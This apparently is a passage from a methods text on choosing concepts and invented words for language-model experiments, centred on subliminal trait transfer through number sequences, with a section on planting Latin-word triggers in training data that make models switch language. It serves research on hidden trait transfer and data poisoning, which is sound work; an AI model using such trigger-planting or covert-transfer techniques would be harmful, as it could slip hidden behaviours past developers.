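| Number of answers | Chance of no otter if the rate is 0.1% | Chance of no otter if the rate is 1% |
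|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 37% |
| 300 | 74% | 5% |
| 628 | 53% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 3,000 | 5% | practically zero |

A hundred answers without an otter are compatible with a rate of either 1% or 0.1%. If none of 299 answers mentions an otter, the experimenter can reject a rate of 1% with 95% confidence. But even if the true rate is 0.1%, there is about a 26% chance that at least one of the 299 answers mentions an otter, in which case the experimenter can't reject 1% at that confidence level.

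A better plan is to fix a cutoff in advance. With 628 answers, the experimenter concludes that the rate is 1% if the otter appears three or more times, and 0.1% if it appears at most twice. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of two or fewer appearances is 5.0%. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance of three or more is 2.6%. This is the smallest sample that keeps both error rates at or below 5%.

This plan can only be used to distinguish between two rates specified beforehand. Comparing two unknown rates, such as the otter's in two models, takes more data. The usual formula for two proportions gives about 1,060 answers from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 0.1% and 1%. Estimating a rate of 0.1% with any precision takes even more, because 10,000 answers would contain ten otters on average, with a standard error of about three.

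All these figures assume independent answers, and answers to the same prompt are not independent if the prompts differ in their rates. An overall rate of 0.1% could mean that one prompt out of 50 produces the otter 5% of the time and the others never do. If *m* is the number of answers per prompt and *r* is the correlation between answers to the same prompt, the effective number of answers is

effective number = total number ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

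If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, then 13 answers to each of 50 prompts give about as much information as 295 independent answers, rather than 650. More answers to the same prompts could never raise that figure above 500, so at this point the experimenter gains more by writing new prompts.

### Repeating the measurement on every model

A baseline from one model is weak evidence about another, even in the same family. Huang and colleagues gave three sizes of Llama the same 20 traveler profiles, and any two sizes had the same most likely destination for only 5% to 30% of the profiles. Switching between the smallest model and either of the others changed the distribution of destinations more than any change to the prompt did. Switching between the two larger models changed it about as much as the most influential prompt changes did.

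Versions of similar size can also have different favorites. *When Every Choice Is Correct* tested three Qwen3 models, two of them variants of the same 4-billion-parameter model, and found no number that was the favorite in all three. An experimenter who updates the student model halfway through a project should therefore measure the baselines again.

Word frequency is no substitute for measuring a model's associations. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in many categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it accounted for only 4 of 828 answers about vegetables. The most common answer in each category averaged 63% of responses. It would have averaged 12% if the models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to their frequency in text. Fictional names also need measuring, because models prefer some to others.

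If the teacher and student are different models, both need norming. The experimenter can then keep only the concepts that rank acceptably in every model, as Tang and colleagues did.

### Free association by a model

A concept with a low baseline rate can still have other strong associations. Free association can reveal them, and the procedure used with people needs little change for models. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers built the LLM World of Words, a public set of association norms from Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave each model more than 10,000 cues, 100 times each, and asked for the first three words it associated with the cue. An experimenter can look up candidate concepts in this set, but other models will need their own norms.

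Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, used this procedure to compare three models with about 100 people per cue from the Small World of Words. They analyzed the first response to each of 490 cues. The typicality score shows how far a source's responses exceed the average human response to the same cue in popularity, in standard deviations. The models' figures are for a temperature of 1:

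| Source | Different first responses per cue | Share answering "beach" with "sand" | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38.4 | 47% | 1.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.5 | 49% | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 | 31% | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.4 | 100% | 2.56 |

Human norms thus predict a model's strongest association fairly well, especially for the largest of the three, whose answers resemble those of one very typical person. They predict the strength of that association much less well. For example, 47% of people answered "sand", while Qwen did so every time. Raising the temperature doesn't fix this mismatch. At 2.0, Mistral gave nearly as many different responses as people did, but its typicality fell to 0.63, and Qwen still averaged only 2.6 different responses per cue.

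The narrow range of answers can also hide weaker associations. Experimenters can look for these by measuring the probability of a suspected response directly, such as "danger" for "wolf", or by asking for more words in each reply. These checks matter most for concepts with an emotional tone. Vintar and Javoršek (2025), in *The truth is no diaper*, found only moderate overlap between people's and models' associations to emotional words, and the models' associations tended to amplify the emotion. A word that human norms rate as slightly unpleasant may therefore have more strongly negative associations in the model.

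### Links to the outcome and the training data

Free association is a search for links of any kind. The experimenter should also test the particular links that could produce the expected result, starting with links to the outcome measure. In a study of hostility, the experimenter would have the untreated model write short passages about each candidate animal, then score them using exactly the same method as for the experiment's final answers. If 30% of the passages about wolves count as hostile, compared with 5% for otters and 6% for badgers (invented figures), the wolf is unsuitable, but the other two would make a reasonable pair.

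A model's associations between a concept and the training data can run in either direction. The experimenter can test whether naming an animal changes the numbers a model produces by mentioning each animal in a prompt, having the untreated model continue some random numbers, and counting how often each number appears. To test the other direction, the experimenter puts a series of numbers before a question about which animal the model prefers. If a run of nines makes the untreated model more likely to answer "cat", it already associates nines with cats.

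Simple counts are useful because number frequencies alone can produce much of the effect. Tang and colleagues recorded how often each number came first in a trained teacher's sequences. They then took sequences from the untrained model and replaced every number with one drawn at random according to those frequencies, which removed any pattern in the order. Students trained on the result still showed 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. The numbers need not be related to animals in the ordinary sense. If a cat teacher produced too many nines, the saying that cats have nine lives might explain it, but a surplus of 417 would be hard to explain by anything the model has read about cats.

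### Similarity of internal representations

An experimenter also needs to know which concepts the model represents in similar ways, since these are the likeliest to move along with the target. With an open model, the calculation is short:

1. Put each word into the same prompt, such as "What is the meaning of the word wolf?", and record the activations at the word's position in one layer. If the word has several tokens, average over them.
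2. Average these vectors over a large set of words, and subtract the average from each one.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

The subtraction is necessary because a model's activation vectors all point in roughly similar directions, so even unrelated words appear close. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, applied this method to 5,000 nouns in eight open models and tested how well the models' answers reflect the resulting similarities. In one task, the model gave five free associations to a noun. In the other, it was given a noun and 16 candidates and picked the two most closely related. Similarities calculated from free associations had a correlation of 0.18 with those calculated from activations, compared with 0.43 for the forced choices. The gap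 was smaller for animals, plants and food than for abstract nouns.

Forced choice is therefore the better option for a closed model, and a short list of candidates keeps the number of questions small. One round for 40 animals takes 120 questions, because each animal's 39 possible partners fit into three sets. Each pair appears together only twice per round, once with each animal as the cue, so the experimenter should shuffle the sets and repeat.

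The average from the other seven models best predicted a model's internal similarities, with a correlation of 0.74. Word associations thus seem to vary much less between models than answer preferences do. An experimenter who can't access the target model's internals can reasonably use several open models to find the animals closest to "wolf", although the eight in this study had only 7 to 14 billion parameters. The experimenter still has to measure baseline rates on the target model itself.

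## Using invented words and fictional entities

When no real concept is suitable, an experimenter can invent one. For example, a study of how a model learns a scientist's birthplace can't use a scientist whose birthplace the model has already learned, but it can use a fictional one. The training data will contain nothing about this person, though the model may still infer things from the name or profession. Ebbinghaus met the same problem with his nonsense syllables, some of which were much easier to learn than others. The model also has to learn what an invented concept is before it can show a preference for it.

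### When to invent a concept

An invented concept is most useful when the model could otherwise answer from memory. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests whether models change a conclusion when new evidence contradicts it. The model reads some general rules, then receives updates one at a time and answers a question after each. Suppose the rules state that birds generally fly, and an update makes one bird an exception. If that bird is a penguin, the model can answer correctly without following the argument, because it already knows that penguins can't fly. *DERELAB* avoids this by giving its entities invented names such as "Kitylu" and "Deraw".

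These entities still have real properties, however. In one example, a "Zibber" is a titanium tool. A model associates tools with certain materials, so inventing the names doesn't remove every association from the task.

Fictional facts serve a similar purpose in training studies. If a model correctly answers a question about a person who doesn't exist, it either learned the answer from passages the experimenter added or guessed it. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) added 130 entries about made-up entities, facts and relationships to the training data of language models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The entries come from a dataset that Hoyeon Chang and colleagues published in 2024. Godey and colleagues left the analysis of these entries to later studies. Published fictions can end up in text collected from the web, so anyone who reuses a public dataset like this should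 first check whether the model has already trained on it.

A rare combination of existing words can sometimes do the job of an invented one. Godey and colleagues also added about 51,000 documents in which three Latin words come before a switch from English to French or German. Each document appeared once in training. The smallest model later switched to French after 91.2% of the French triggers and to German after 89.6% of the German ones. Latin is closer to French than to German, and the models had trained mainly on French and English, so an existing association should have favored French. The small difference suggests that any such association mattered little. (The largest model reached 99% for both languages, which leaves almost no room for a difference.)

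### Generating invented words

The simplest way to invent a word is to change a letter or two of a real one, such as turning "clean" into "cleam". New, Bourgin and colleagues (2023) point out in *UniPseudo* that people can often still recognize the original, especially in longer words such as "addomen". Language models are trained on many spelling mistakes, so they will probably recognize "abdomen" too.

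Psychologists prefer to build invented words from parts of real ones. Wuggy, a program from 2010, splits the syllables of real words into pieces, such as the "l", "a" and "mp" of "lamp", and recombines them. The experimenter supplies a real word as a template, and Wuggy looks for combinations whose pieces are about as common as the template's. If it finds none, it gradually relaxes this requirement.

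Many automatically generated words are unusable. *Why 'piss' is ruder than 'pee'?*, a study of how the sound of words affects their emotional meaning, used Wuggy to generate five alternatives to each of 1,500 common German nouns. The researchers dropped any candidate that differed from a real word by only one letter, then kept the most unusual remaining candidate for each noun. They then removed 187 words that still looked or sounded too much like real ones, such as "absads", which resembles "Absatz" (paragraph), and another 190 with letter combinations that are rare or impossible in German. This left 1,123 words, so about a quarter of those that passed the automatic filter were rejected.

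UniPseudo, the program that New and colleagues wrote, uses overlapping groups of three letters, or trigrams. It makes a six-letter word as follows:

1. The experimenter supplies at least 100 real six-letter words of the desired kind, such as nouns.
2. The program picks a trigram from the beginnings of these words at random, with common trigrams more likely.
3. It picks another trigram from those that start at the second letter, choosing only among those that begin with the last two letters of the first trigram.
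4. It repeats this step for the third and fourth letters, which completes the word.

For example, the program made "tensus" from French words by taking "ten" from "tennis", "ens" from "pensée", "nsu" from "consul" and "sus" from "dessus". The probability of producing this word is

P(tensus) = P₁(ten) × P₂(ens | en) × P₃(nsu | ns) × P₄(sus | su)

where the small numbers give the position at which each trigram starts. An experimenter can calculate this product for every candidate and choose words that are about equally typical of the language.

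Invented words resemble the words they are generated from, so a list of verbs produces words that look like verbs, and a list of animals would produce words that sound like animals. For words of three to five letters, New and colleagues recommend using pairs of letters instead of trigrams, which give results too close to existing words. They also advise generating three times as many words as needed and choosing by hand. Checking by hand is useful because their own examples of invented English verbs include "yelped" and "railed", which are real words.

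Sadhu and colleagues adapted this approach for language models. Their generator is a character-level Markov n-gram model, which chooses each letter based on the few letters before it, with separate probabilities for the beginning, middle and end of a word. Smoothing gives a small probability to letter sequences that don't occur in the source words, so the generator can produce those too. For words that should look like nouns or adjectives, they fix the ending in advance. They then filter out real English words and any words with repeated characters or unpronounceable runs of consonants.

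They conclude that the resulting words have no prior meaning in any trained model. This is too strong, because one of their invented tools is called "Atool", which contains the word "tool". A filter that rejects real words won't catch a real word inside an invented one. Their source lists also included words related to the entities' domains, which may have made such overlaps more likely.

An experimenter working with language models should therefore also check how the model's tokenizer splits each candidate word, and reject any word that contains a meaningful piece or splits into an unusual number of tokens. They should also ask the untreated model what it associates with each word, as they would for a real word.

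### Constructing terms and entities that don't exist

For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invent technical terms and proper names that sound plausible but refer to nothing. To make a technical term, they first join parts of existing words, so "enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule". They then replace half the words in a real term with these invented words, so "nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry". To name events, places and creative works, they combine a common pattern, such as "Battle for", with a more specific phrase from the same category, such as "Wagner".

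Next, they searched for each result in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents, and kept only those with no exact match in any of four capitalization styles. This left 62,411 concepts. An exact search can miss different spellings, and Dolma contains nothing newer than 2023. In further checks on part of the set, a web search flagged 4.6% of the concepts as existing, and 6.9% had a variant that appears in Dolma. Removing these didn't change the main findings of a study with thousands of concepts, but a single mistake could matter in an experiment with only six. An experimenter using so few can search for each name by hand.

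Most of these names consist of real words or recognizable parts of them. They are useful for testing whether a model admits that it doesn't know something, which Jung and Gonen wanted to study, but "Convulorrhea" would be a poor choice for a neutral concept.

### Adding a new word to the vocabulary

An experimenter with access to a model's weights can add a new token to the vocabulary instead of spelling an invented word with existing tokens. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) train a new token to carry a meaning. They train only the token's embedding, the vector that represents it in the model's input, and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

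The training prompts are ordinary questions followed by a request for a certain kind of answer, with the new token in place of the adjective. If the token should mean "brief", the desired response is short and the rejected one is the model's usual answer. Training searches for the embedding *e* that minimizes

average over examples of *L*(prompt containing *e*, desired response, rejected response)

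The loss *L* falls as the desired response becomes more probable, both relative to the rejected response and relative to the original model. Hewitt and colleagues trained on 700 questions, with three responses to each, and tested seven meanings in Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. On average, the new tokens closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual behavior and the training examples, but the token for long answers closed only 36%.

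Even a new token is not neutral at first, because its embedding needs initial values, and Hewitt and colleagues copied these from existing words. They used "accurate" for the three meanings that concern length and "single" for the other four, which include flattery and wrong answers. "Single" would have been a bad starting point for a token meaning "single-sentence", as would "accurate" for one meaning "wrong". Each word has many associations, but they are irrelevant to the behaviors it was used for.

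Asking the model for synonyms of a new token can reveal what it has learned about that token. For the single-sentence token, Gemma's synonyms included "lack". When Hewitt and colleagues added "Give me a lack answer" to their questions, Gemma's average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's median response shrank from 37 to 4. They compared these prompts with the questions alone, so part of the drop may come from asking for any unusual kind of answer, but a word that looks harmless in human norms can still strongly affect a model's behavior.

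In this setup, the model can read the new token but can't produce it. This is a major limitation for preference experiments, because the model can never answer with the token when asked for its favorite animal.

### Why invented items are not neutral

People find meaning in the parts of an invented word. *The English Pseudoword Lexicon Project (EPLeP)* (Marson, Bonandrini and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people decide whether a string of letters is a real word. People take longer to reject "gasful" than "gasfil" because "gasful" consists of a real stem and a real suffix. They are also slower to reject invented words whose estimated meanings resemble those of many real words. To generate words without a stem-and-suffix structure, Marson and colleagues started with 49,666 candidates from the pseudoword generator Wuggy. They excluded long words, words that appeared in large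 text collections, and words that ended in "s" or one of the suffixes under study, which left 19,694.

Language models go further and may supply a complete definition. Jung and Gonen asked six open models about their non-existent concepts. On average, the models treated a concept as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, but 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. Models differed greatly. On a smaller set of terms, Gemma 3 12B treated the term as real 87% of the time when asked what it meant, and Qwen 3 8B only 9%. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a much newer model, did so 42% of the time.

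These made-up answers can look like knowledge that the experimenter taught the model. When Jung and Gonen asked where the "Delta Air train crash" took place, Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York. If an experimenter had planned to teach the model about an invented crash in New York, the untrained model would seem to know about it already. The experimenter should therefore ask the untrained model every test question and replace any fact that it guesses too often. A refusal doesn't rule out associations. Of 64 responses in which models declined to answer, 36% still made specific claims about related concepts.

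Rare strings can cause similar problems. *DreamBooth* (2022) introduced a way to teach an image generator to draw a particular subject, such as someone's dog, from three to five photographs. The training prompt is "a [V] dog", where [V] is an identifier that should mean nothing to the model. Existing English words worked poorly because the model had already learned meanings for them. Random letters were risky too, because the tokenizer might split them into single letters, which have strong associations. The method therefore uses rare tokens from the tokenizer's vocabulary. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives the range as tokens 5,000 to 10,000 for the text model T5-XXL.

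The original code wasn't public, however, and *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that the definition of rarity remained unclear. The earliest open version used the string "sks" instead, and many later users copied it. SKS is also the name of a Soviet rifle, and users reported that guns sometimes appeared in their pictures. These reports are anecdotal, but users could easily have checked for this risk by generating a few images from "sks" alone before training.

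*Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2022) selects a token more carefully. It counts how often each of 49,408 tokens appears in 200,000 image captions, and chooses one that appears about five to ten times, consists of letters and isn't part of another token. Counting measures how rare a token is, but not what it evokes. If all ten captions containing a token mention rifles, the token is rare but has a single, very strong association.

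### Preferences among numbers, names and cities

Models also prefer some items for reasons that have little to do with meaning. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* with three sets of about 200 items: random numbers from 0 to 999, the 100 most common female and 100 most common male first names in the 2020 US census, and fictional cities that they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to list.

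Blumer and colleagues arranged each set in a random circle and paired neighboring items, so that every item appeared in exactly two pairs. They asked each model to choose between the items in each pair, using both orders and 50 differently worded questions. For a full set, this gives 200 pairs × 2 orders × 50 questions = 20,000 choices per model. For each feature, they calculated how often the model chose the item with more of that feature. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

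| Feature of the item | Set | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 Mini | Qwen 3.5 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | Numbers | 70%† | 78%† | 79%† | 76%† | 72%† |
| Starts with a vowel | Names | 76%† | 74%† | 60% | 74%† | 75%† |
| Starts with a vowel | Cities | 64% | 64% | 53% | 64% | – |
| More soft sounds | Names | 60%† | 59% | 53% | 62%† | 60%† |
| More soft sounds | Cities | 57% | 60%† | 57% | 61%† | – |
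| Shown first in the question | Names | 52%† | 51% | 82%† | 51% | 57%† |
| Shown first in the question | Cities | 51% | 47%† | 51% | 39%† | – |
| Earlier in the original list | Cities | 44% | 42% | 49% | 48% | – |

† Statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The preferences for larger numbers and for names that start with a vowel are strong and appear in most of the models. The evidence on soft sounds is weaker. (The "bouba" of the title refers to experiments in which people match "bouba" to round shapes and "kiki" to spiky ones.) For comparison, Blumer and colleagues ranked the items at random three times. In one random ranking, names with more soft sounds came out ahead 58% of the time, and in one, cities that start with a vowel came out ahead 61% of the time. With only 200 items, a preference for a few particular names can look like a preference for a sound,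 so the results for cities that start with a vowel are inconclusive.

The effect of a city's place in the original list is also uncertain. The figures lean towards cities that Gemini generated later, but none is significant, and Blumer and colleagues say in one passage that models prefer later cities and in another that they prefer earlier ones. The order of options within the question clearly matters for some models. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first of two names 82% of the time, and GPT-5 Mini chose the second of two cities 61% of the time, so it is essential to ask each question in both orders.

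Raw win rates can also hide a preference. Multiples of ten won only 37% to 52% of their ordinary comparisons. But when Blumer and colleagues compared numbers that were otherwise as similar as possible, being a multiple of ten raised the win rate by 31 to 35 percentage points. Experimenters testing a feature of invented names should likewise compare names that differ in little else.

Only the cities are directly relevant to invented concepts, and many of them are not invented. Gemini's list includes Rome, Athens, Narnia and 18 locations from the video game *The Sims 4*. Models tended to prefer ancient cities, mythical places and the Sims locations, and to reject names based on medieval trades, such as "Wainwright's Wheel". Length may partly explain this, since models also tended to choose shorter names. Asking a model for fictional names is a poor way to get unfamiliar ones unless the experimenter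 checks every name.

### What an invented concept costs

The model must first learn the invented concept, and this training creates new associations. If the training passages describe an invented animal as small and gentle, the model may later prefer it for those qualities. The control model needs the same passages, and each name should be paired with each description across different copies of the model. Otherwise, the experimenter can't separate the effect of the name from that of the description. A name to which the model initially assigns a very low probability may also appear in unrelated contexts after training, as Sun and colleagues found with real words.

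Teaching also changes the baseline. Suppose an invented animal's name has three tokens. When the untrained model answers a question about its favorite animal, the first token has a probability of 0.1%, and each of the others has a probability of 1% given the tokens before it. The whole name then has a probability of one in ten million, which is too low to measure by sampling a practical number of answers. Text about the animal teaches the model to complete the name, so the last two probabilities rise to nearly 100%. The name becomes almost 10,000 times as likely, even though the probability of its first token hasn't changed.

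The useful baseline is therefore the one measured after the lessons and before the manipulation. In this example it is only 0.1%, which makes a floor effect likely. Offering the model a choice between two invented animals helps, because the baseline should then be closer to 50%. The experimenter would have to present the animals in both orders and use each as the target in turn, since the model may choose one name more often because of its first letter or sound.

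### Choosing between familiar, rare and invented concepts

Familiar concepts should be the first choice whenever the model has to name them or express a preference for them. They are suitable if the experimenter has measured their baseline rates and found no association that could produce the outcome.

If every familiar candidate fails, the next choice is a rare but real concept. The experimenter should first ask the untreated model to describe it in several separate conversations. If the descriptions are accurate and consistent, the model knows the concept well enough. Otherwise, the concept offers little advantage over an invented one. Jung and Gonen found that a model's tendency to decline questions about non-existent concepts correlated more strongly with its tendency to decline questions about rare concepts (0.78) than about common ones (0.31).

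An invented concept is worth using only if the model could produce the measured answer from existing knowledge of any real concept, and the experiment can include a stage that teaches the model the invented one. The experimenter should then use several names from the same generator, with the same number of tokens and similar first letters, because a single name could have an association that none of the checks reveals.

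## Choosing traits for transfer experiments

Familiar concepts are the natural choice for a trait-transfer experiment, which asks a model to name the probe concept as its favorite, but they differ greatly in how well they transfer. The same training procedure can make a student model name one animal far more often, a second as often as before, and a third less often. The result of testing a single animal may therefore depend more on that animal than on how well traits transfer in general.

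### The standard design

Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced the design, and van der Weijden and colleagues reused their code on three open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Ministral-8B. The steps are the same for every trait:

1. A system prompt gives the teacher its trait and tells it to fill its answers with love for the target.
2. The teacher continues 30,000 short series of numbers, adding up to ten numbers between 0 and 999 to each.
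3. A filter removes anything that isn't a correctly formatted list of numbers. The experimenter keeps 10,000 of the remaining lists, so that every trait has the same amount of training data.
4. The student trains on these lists for three passes, which change only a small set of added weights, called a low-rank adapter.
5. The control student trains in the same way on lists from a model without the system prompt.
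6. Both students answer 50 differently worded questions about their favorite animal, 100 times each. The experimenter compares how often the target appears in the two sets of 5,000 answers.

Van der Weijden and colleagues trained five students for each trait, each with different starting values for the adapter and a different data order. All five used the same 10,000 lists, so the spread between them doesn't show how much the result would change with new numbers from the same teacher.

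The target's name appears only in the system prompt and the final count, so experimenters can easily swap one trait for another, and nothing in the procedure requires them to justify their choice.

### How researchers have picked their traits

The replication began with ten animals from the original work: the dog, dragon, dragonfly, eagle, elephant, lion, panda, phoenix, tiger and wolf. According to van der Weijden and colleagues, the original paper gives no protocol for choosing traits beyond the animals and trees in its main experiments. But Tang and colleagues write that Cloud and colleagues chose their targets by testing which animals the model tends to prefer.

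These accounts are compatible, since researchers can look at a model's favorites without following a written rule about how many to take or how popular they must be. But the difference affects how far the results generalize. If all the targets were favorites, the experiments show that favorites can transfer, but not that an arbitrary preference can.

For their new categories, van der Weijden and colleagues asked the models to name actors and politicians. They then took two names each from the head, middle and tail of the distribution of answers, including people from North America, Europe and Asia. Sampling from the whole distribution improves on testing favorites alone because it can show whether transfer depends on how often the model already gives an answer. But with only two names at each level, an experimenter can't separate the effect of popularity from that of region. Van der Weijden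 and colleagues acknowledge that they relied partly on their own judgment.

Other researchers have deliberately chosen traits with a higher baseline rate. Tang and colleagues ranked single-token animals by their probability before training and used some of the highest-ranked. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, chose the cat, lion and panda because preliminary tests showed a measurable preference for each.

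The number of targets is usually small. Hadley and Gultepe had 55 candidate animals but generally evaluated about eight in each setup. They warn that, because animals vary so much, this small sample has probably skewed some of their results.

### Results that depend on the trait

Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed that animal preferences can transfer through numbers. The effects for the eagle, panda and phoenix were slightly larger than in the original work. In Qwen, however, students trained on numbers from a teacher that loved the elephant, dog or tiger named that animal less often than the control student did. Gemma showed smaller effects than Qwen, and Ministral showed almost none for any category.

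Politicians transferred significantly more strongly than animals. Actors also transferred more strongly than animals, but not significantly. Van der Weijden and colleagues suggest that models may have stronger and more distinctive representations of socially loaded targets. The difference could also come from how they chose the names. They measured transfer with the log-odds ratio, which can reach much higher values for names with very low baselines, and they deliberately took some politicians from the tail. The actors were chosen by the same procedure, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but the two groups may still have had different baselines. A fair comparison between categories needs members with similar baseline rates.

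Training also changed the form of the answers. Van der Weijden and colleagues had another model sort the responses into valid answers, refusals and other responses. For animals, about 99% of the responses from Qwen and its control students were valid, compared with only about 50% from the trait students. Most of the rest neither answered nor refused clearly, and some expressed a love of the animal outside the requested format.

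Invalid responses could make an animal seem to transfer backwards. Suppose the control student names the tiger in 10% of its responses, and the trait student names it equally often among valid answers. If half of the trait student's responses are invalid and none of those mentions a tiger, the tiger's overall rate falls to about 5%. That gives a log-odds ratio of about −0.7, even though the preference hasn't changed. Invalid responses could also inflate the rate, because the count includes any response that contains the animal's name. The 50% figure combines all ten animals, so it can't show whether either error affected the elephant, dog or tiger. An experimenter can check by comparing each animal's rate among all responses with its rate among valid answers.

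Refusals made the results for politicians harder to interpret. Qwen and its control students declined to name a favorite politician in about 20% to 25% of responses, and the trait students declined less often. If refusals disappeared, every politician's rate would rise by between a quarter and a third, even if the model's order of preference stayed the same. This can't explain the largest effects, such as Donald Trump's rise from 0.06% to 78%, but it could explain a rise from 10% to 13%. When a model is reluctant to discuss a target, a change in the target's rate may therefore reflect a change in willingness to answer as well as a change in preference.

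Even a general conclusion about the method can depend on which animal is tested. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that transfer became stronger as they shortened the numbers from three digits to two and then to one, although they had expected shorter numbers to carry less of the trait. The panda was the only exception, so an experiment using only pandas would have missed the pattern.

The panda is not consistently a good or bad choice. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, students chose one of six animal pictures. When the panda teacher always wrote its most likely number, a 3-billion-parameter student chose the panda in 40.4% of trials, compared with 30.5% for the control student. When the teacher sampled its numbers instead, the difference was only 1.6 percentage points. In a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, the dolphin had the largest effect under both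 methods. Success with one animal in one model is therefore weak evidence that the same animal will work with another model or sampling method.

### Which traits transfer?

According to Blank and colleagues, a trait prompt acts much like a steering vector, which the student learns from the teacher's numbers. The trait appears only if the vector is strong enough to change the model's answers.

They tested this with 16 animals. For each, they added the trait prompt's vector to the untreated model, asked about its favorite animal, and recorded the highest rate at which it named the target. Separately, they trained a student on numbers from the corresponding teacher and recorded how often the student named the target.

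In Qwen2.5-7B, the two rates had a rank correlation of 0.752. Steering never made the model name raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of these transferred. Steering also predicted transfer in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. In Qwen, steering towards the peacock worked well, but the student showed no transfer after two passes through the training data. After ten passes, the student named the peacock about as often as the steered model did, so some apparent failures may reflect too little training.

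Both measures in the correlation are final rates rather than changes, so an animal that the model already names often would score high on both even if neither steering nor training had any effect. Subtracting each animal's baseline rate would make the test more convincing.

Hadley and Gultepe also found evidence against part of the explanation. They trained a steering vector on a teacher's numbers, leaving the rest of the student unchanged. This worked when a steering vector had given the teacher its trait, but not reliably when a system prompt had. They conclude that a prompt changes activations in ways too complicated for a single vector to reproduce. The two studies used mostly different models, though, and steering can predict which animals transfer even if it isn't the whole mechanism.

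Tang and colleagues question whether steering adds anything to a simpler measure. They made 102 teachers from one small model, Pythia-160M, by training it to prefer dogs with different settings, such as the learning rate and number of passes. For each teacher, they measured three things:

- the teacher's own preference, meaning the probability it gives to "dog" after preference prompts;
- steerability, meaning how much the teacher's vector raises that probability in the untreated model;
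- transfer, meaning how much more probable "dog" becomes in the student than in its control.

Steerability had a rank correlation of 0.796 with transfer, similar to what Blank and colleagues found. But the teacher's preference had a correlation of 0.859 and alone explained 73.8% of the variance in the transfer ranks. Adding steerability raised that by only 0.3 percentage points. After Tang and colleagues controlled for teacher preference, the correlation between steerability and transfer was −0.10, which they could not distinguish from zero.

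This finding doesn't contradict the one about raccoons and frogs, because all 102 teachers preferred dogs. Steerability does little to predict which of several dog teachers will transfer best, but it may still help in choosing between a dog and a frog. Testing this would require measuring both teacher preference and steerability across many animals.

Steerability is probably more useful there because teacher preference would hardly vary. A model instructed to love frogs will probably name frogs nearly every time, and a model instructed to love dogs will probably name dogs just as reliably, which leaves almost no difference in preference to predict transfer from. Tang and colleagues encountered this limit even among dog teachers. Sixty of these teachers gave "dog" a probability above 99%, yet the probability of "dog" in their students ranged from 3.6% to 96.8%. In a separate experiment, they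 taught the preference through documents. Putting the statements about the animal at the start of each document rather than the end greatly reduced transfer, even though the teachers were about equally biased. A strong preference in the teacher is therefore necessary for transfer but does not guarantee it.

The animals that fail also differ between models. Steering and transfer both failed for rabbits in Qwen, but rabbits were among the favorite animals that Tang and colleagues selected for Pythia. The preference for dogs moved opposite to the intended direction in Qwen but transferred strongly in Pythia. Copying a list of suitable animals from one study to the next would therefore be a mistake.

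### The trait-transfer matrix

Even when the target becomes more likely, the student may not have learned that particular trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tested this by measuring every student on every trait in a set. They arranged the results in a trait-transfer matrix, in which each row stands for a teacher's trait and each column for a possible answer from the student. The entry for teacher trait *z* and answer *z′* is

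SL(*z*, *z′*) = average over questions of log [P(*z′* | question, after training) ÷ P(*z′* | question, before training)]

The logarithm is natural, so a gain of 1 nat means the answer has become about 2.7 times as likely. Diagonal entries, where *z* and *z′* are the same, measure ordinary transfer. Off-diagonal entries measure how much a teacher's data changes the student's preference for something else. The matrix need not be symmetric, since emerald data might promote green more than green data promotes emerald.

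In one of their experiments, training on numbers from a teacher that preferred emerald raised the log-probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". The following invented numbers show how the calculation works with two questions:

| Invented numbers for an emerald teacher | "Emerald" | "Green" |
|---|---|---|
| First question, before and after training | 0.01% → 0.04% | 0.5% → 10% |
| Gain in nats | 1.39 | 3.00 |
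| Second question, before and after training | 0.02% → 0.04% | 1% → 10% |
| Gain in nats | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Matrix entry (average gain) | 1.04 | 2.65 |

The results for "emerald" and "green" together suggest that the student acquired a broader preference for greens. An experimenter who recorded only "emerald", which became nearly three times as likely, would conclude that the preference for emerald had transferred.

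Zhao and Zhong tested 30 colors, 30 animals and 30 cities in ten conditions each. The conditions covered five models and several kinds of training data, including numbers, chemical symbols, math solutions and code. In 678 of the 900 cases (75.3%), at least one competing trait gained more than the teacher's trait. In 508 cases, a competitor from the same group did so, such as a color of similar hue or a city in the same region. Many of the gaps were not small, with the teacher's trait behind by more than 1 nat in 418 cases.

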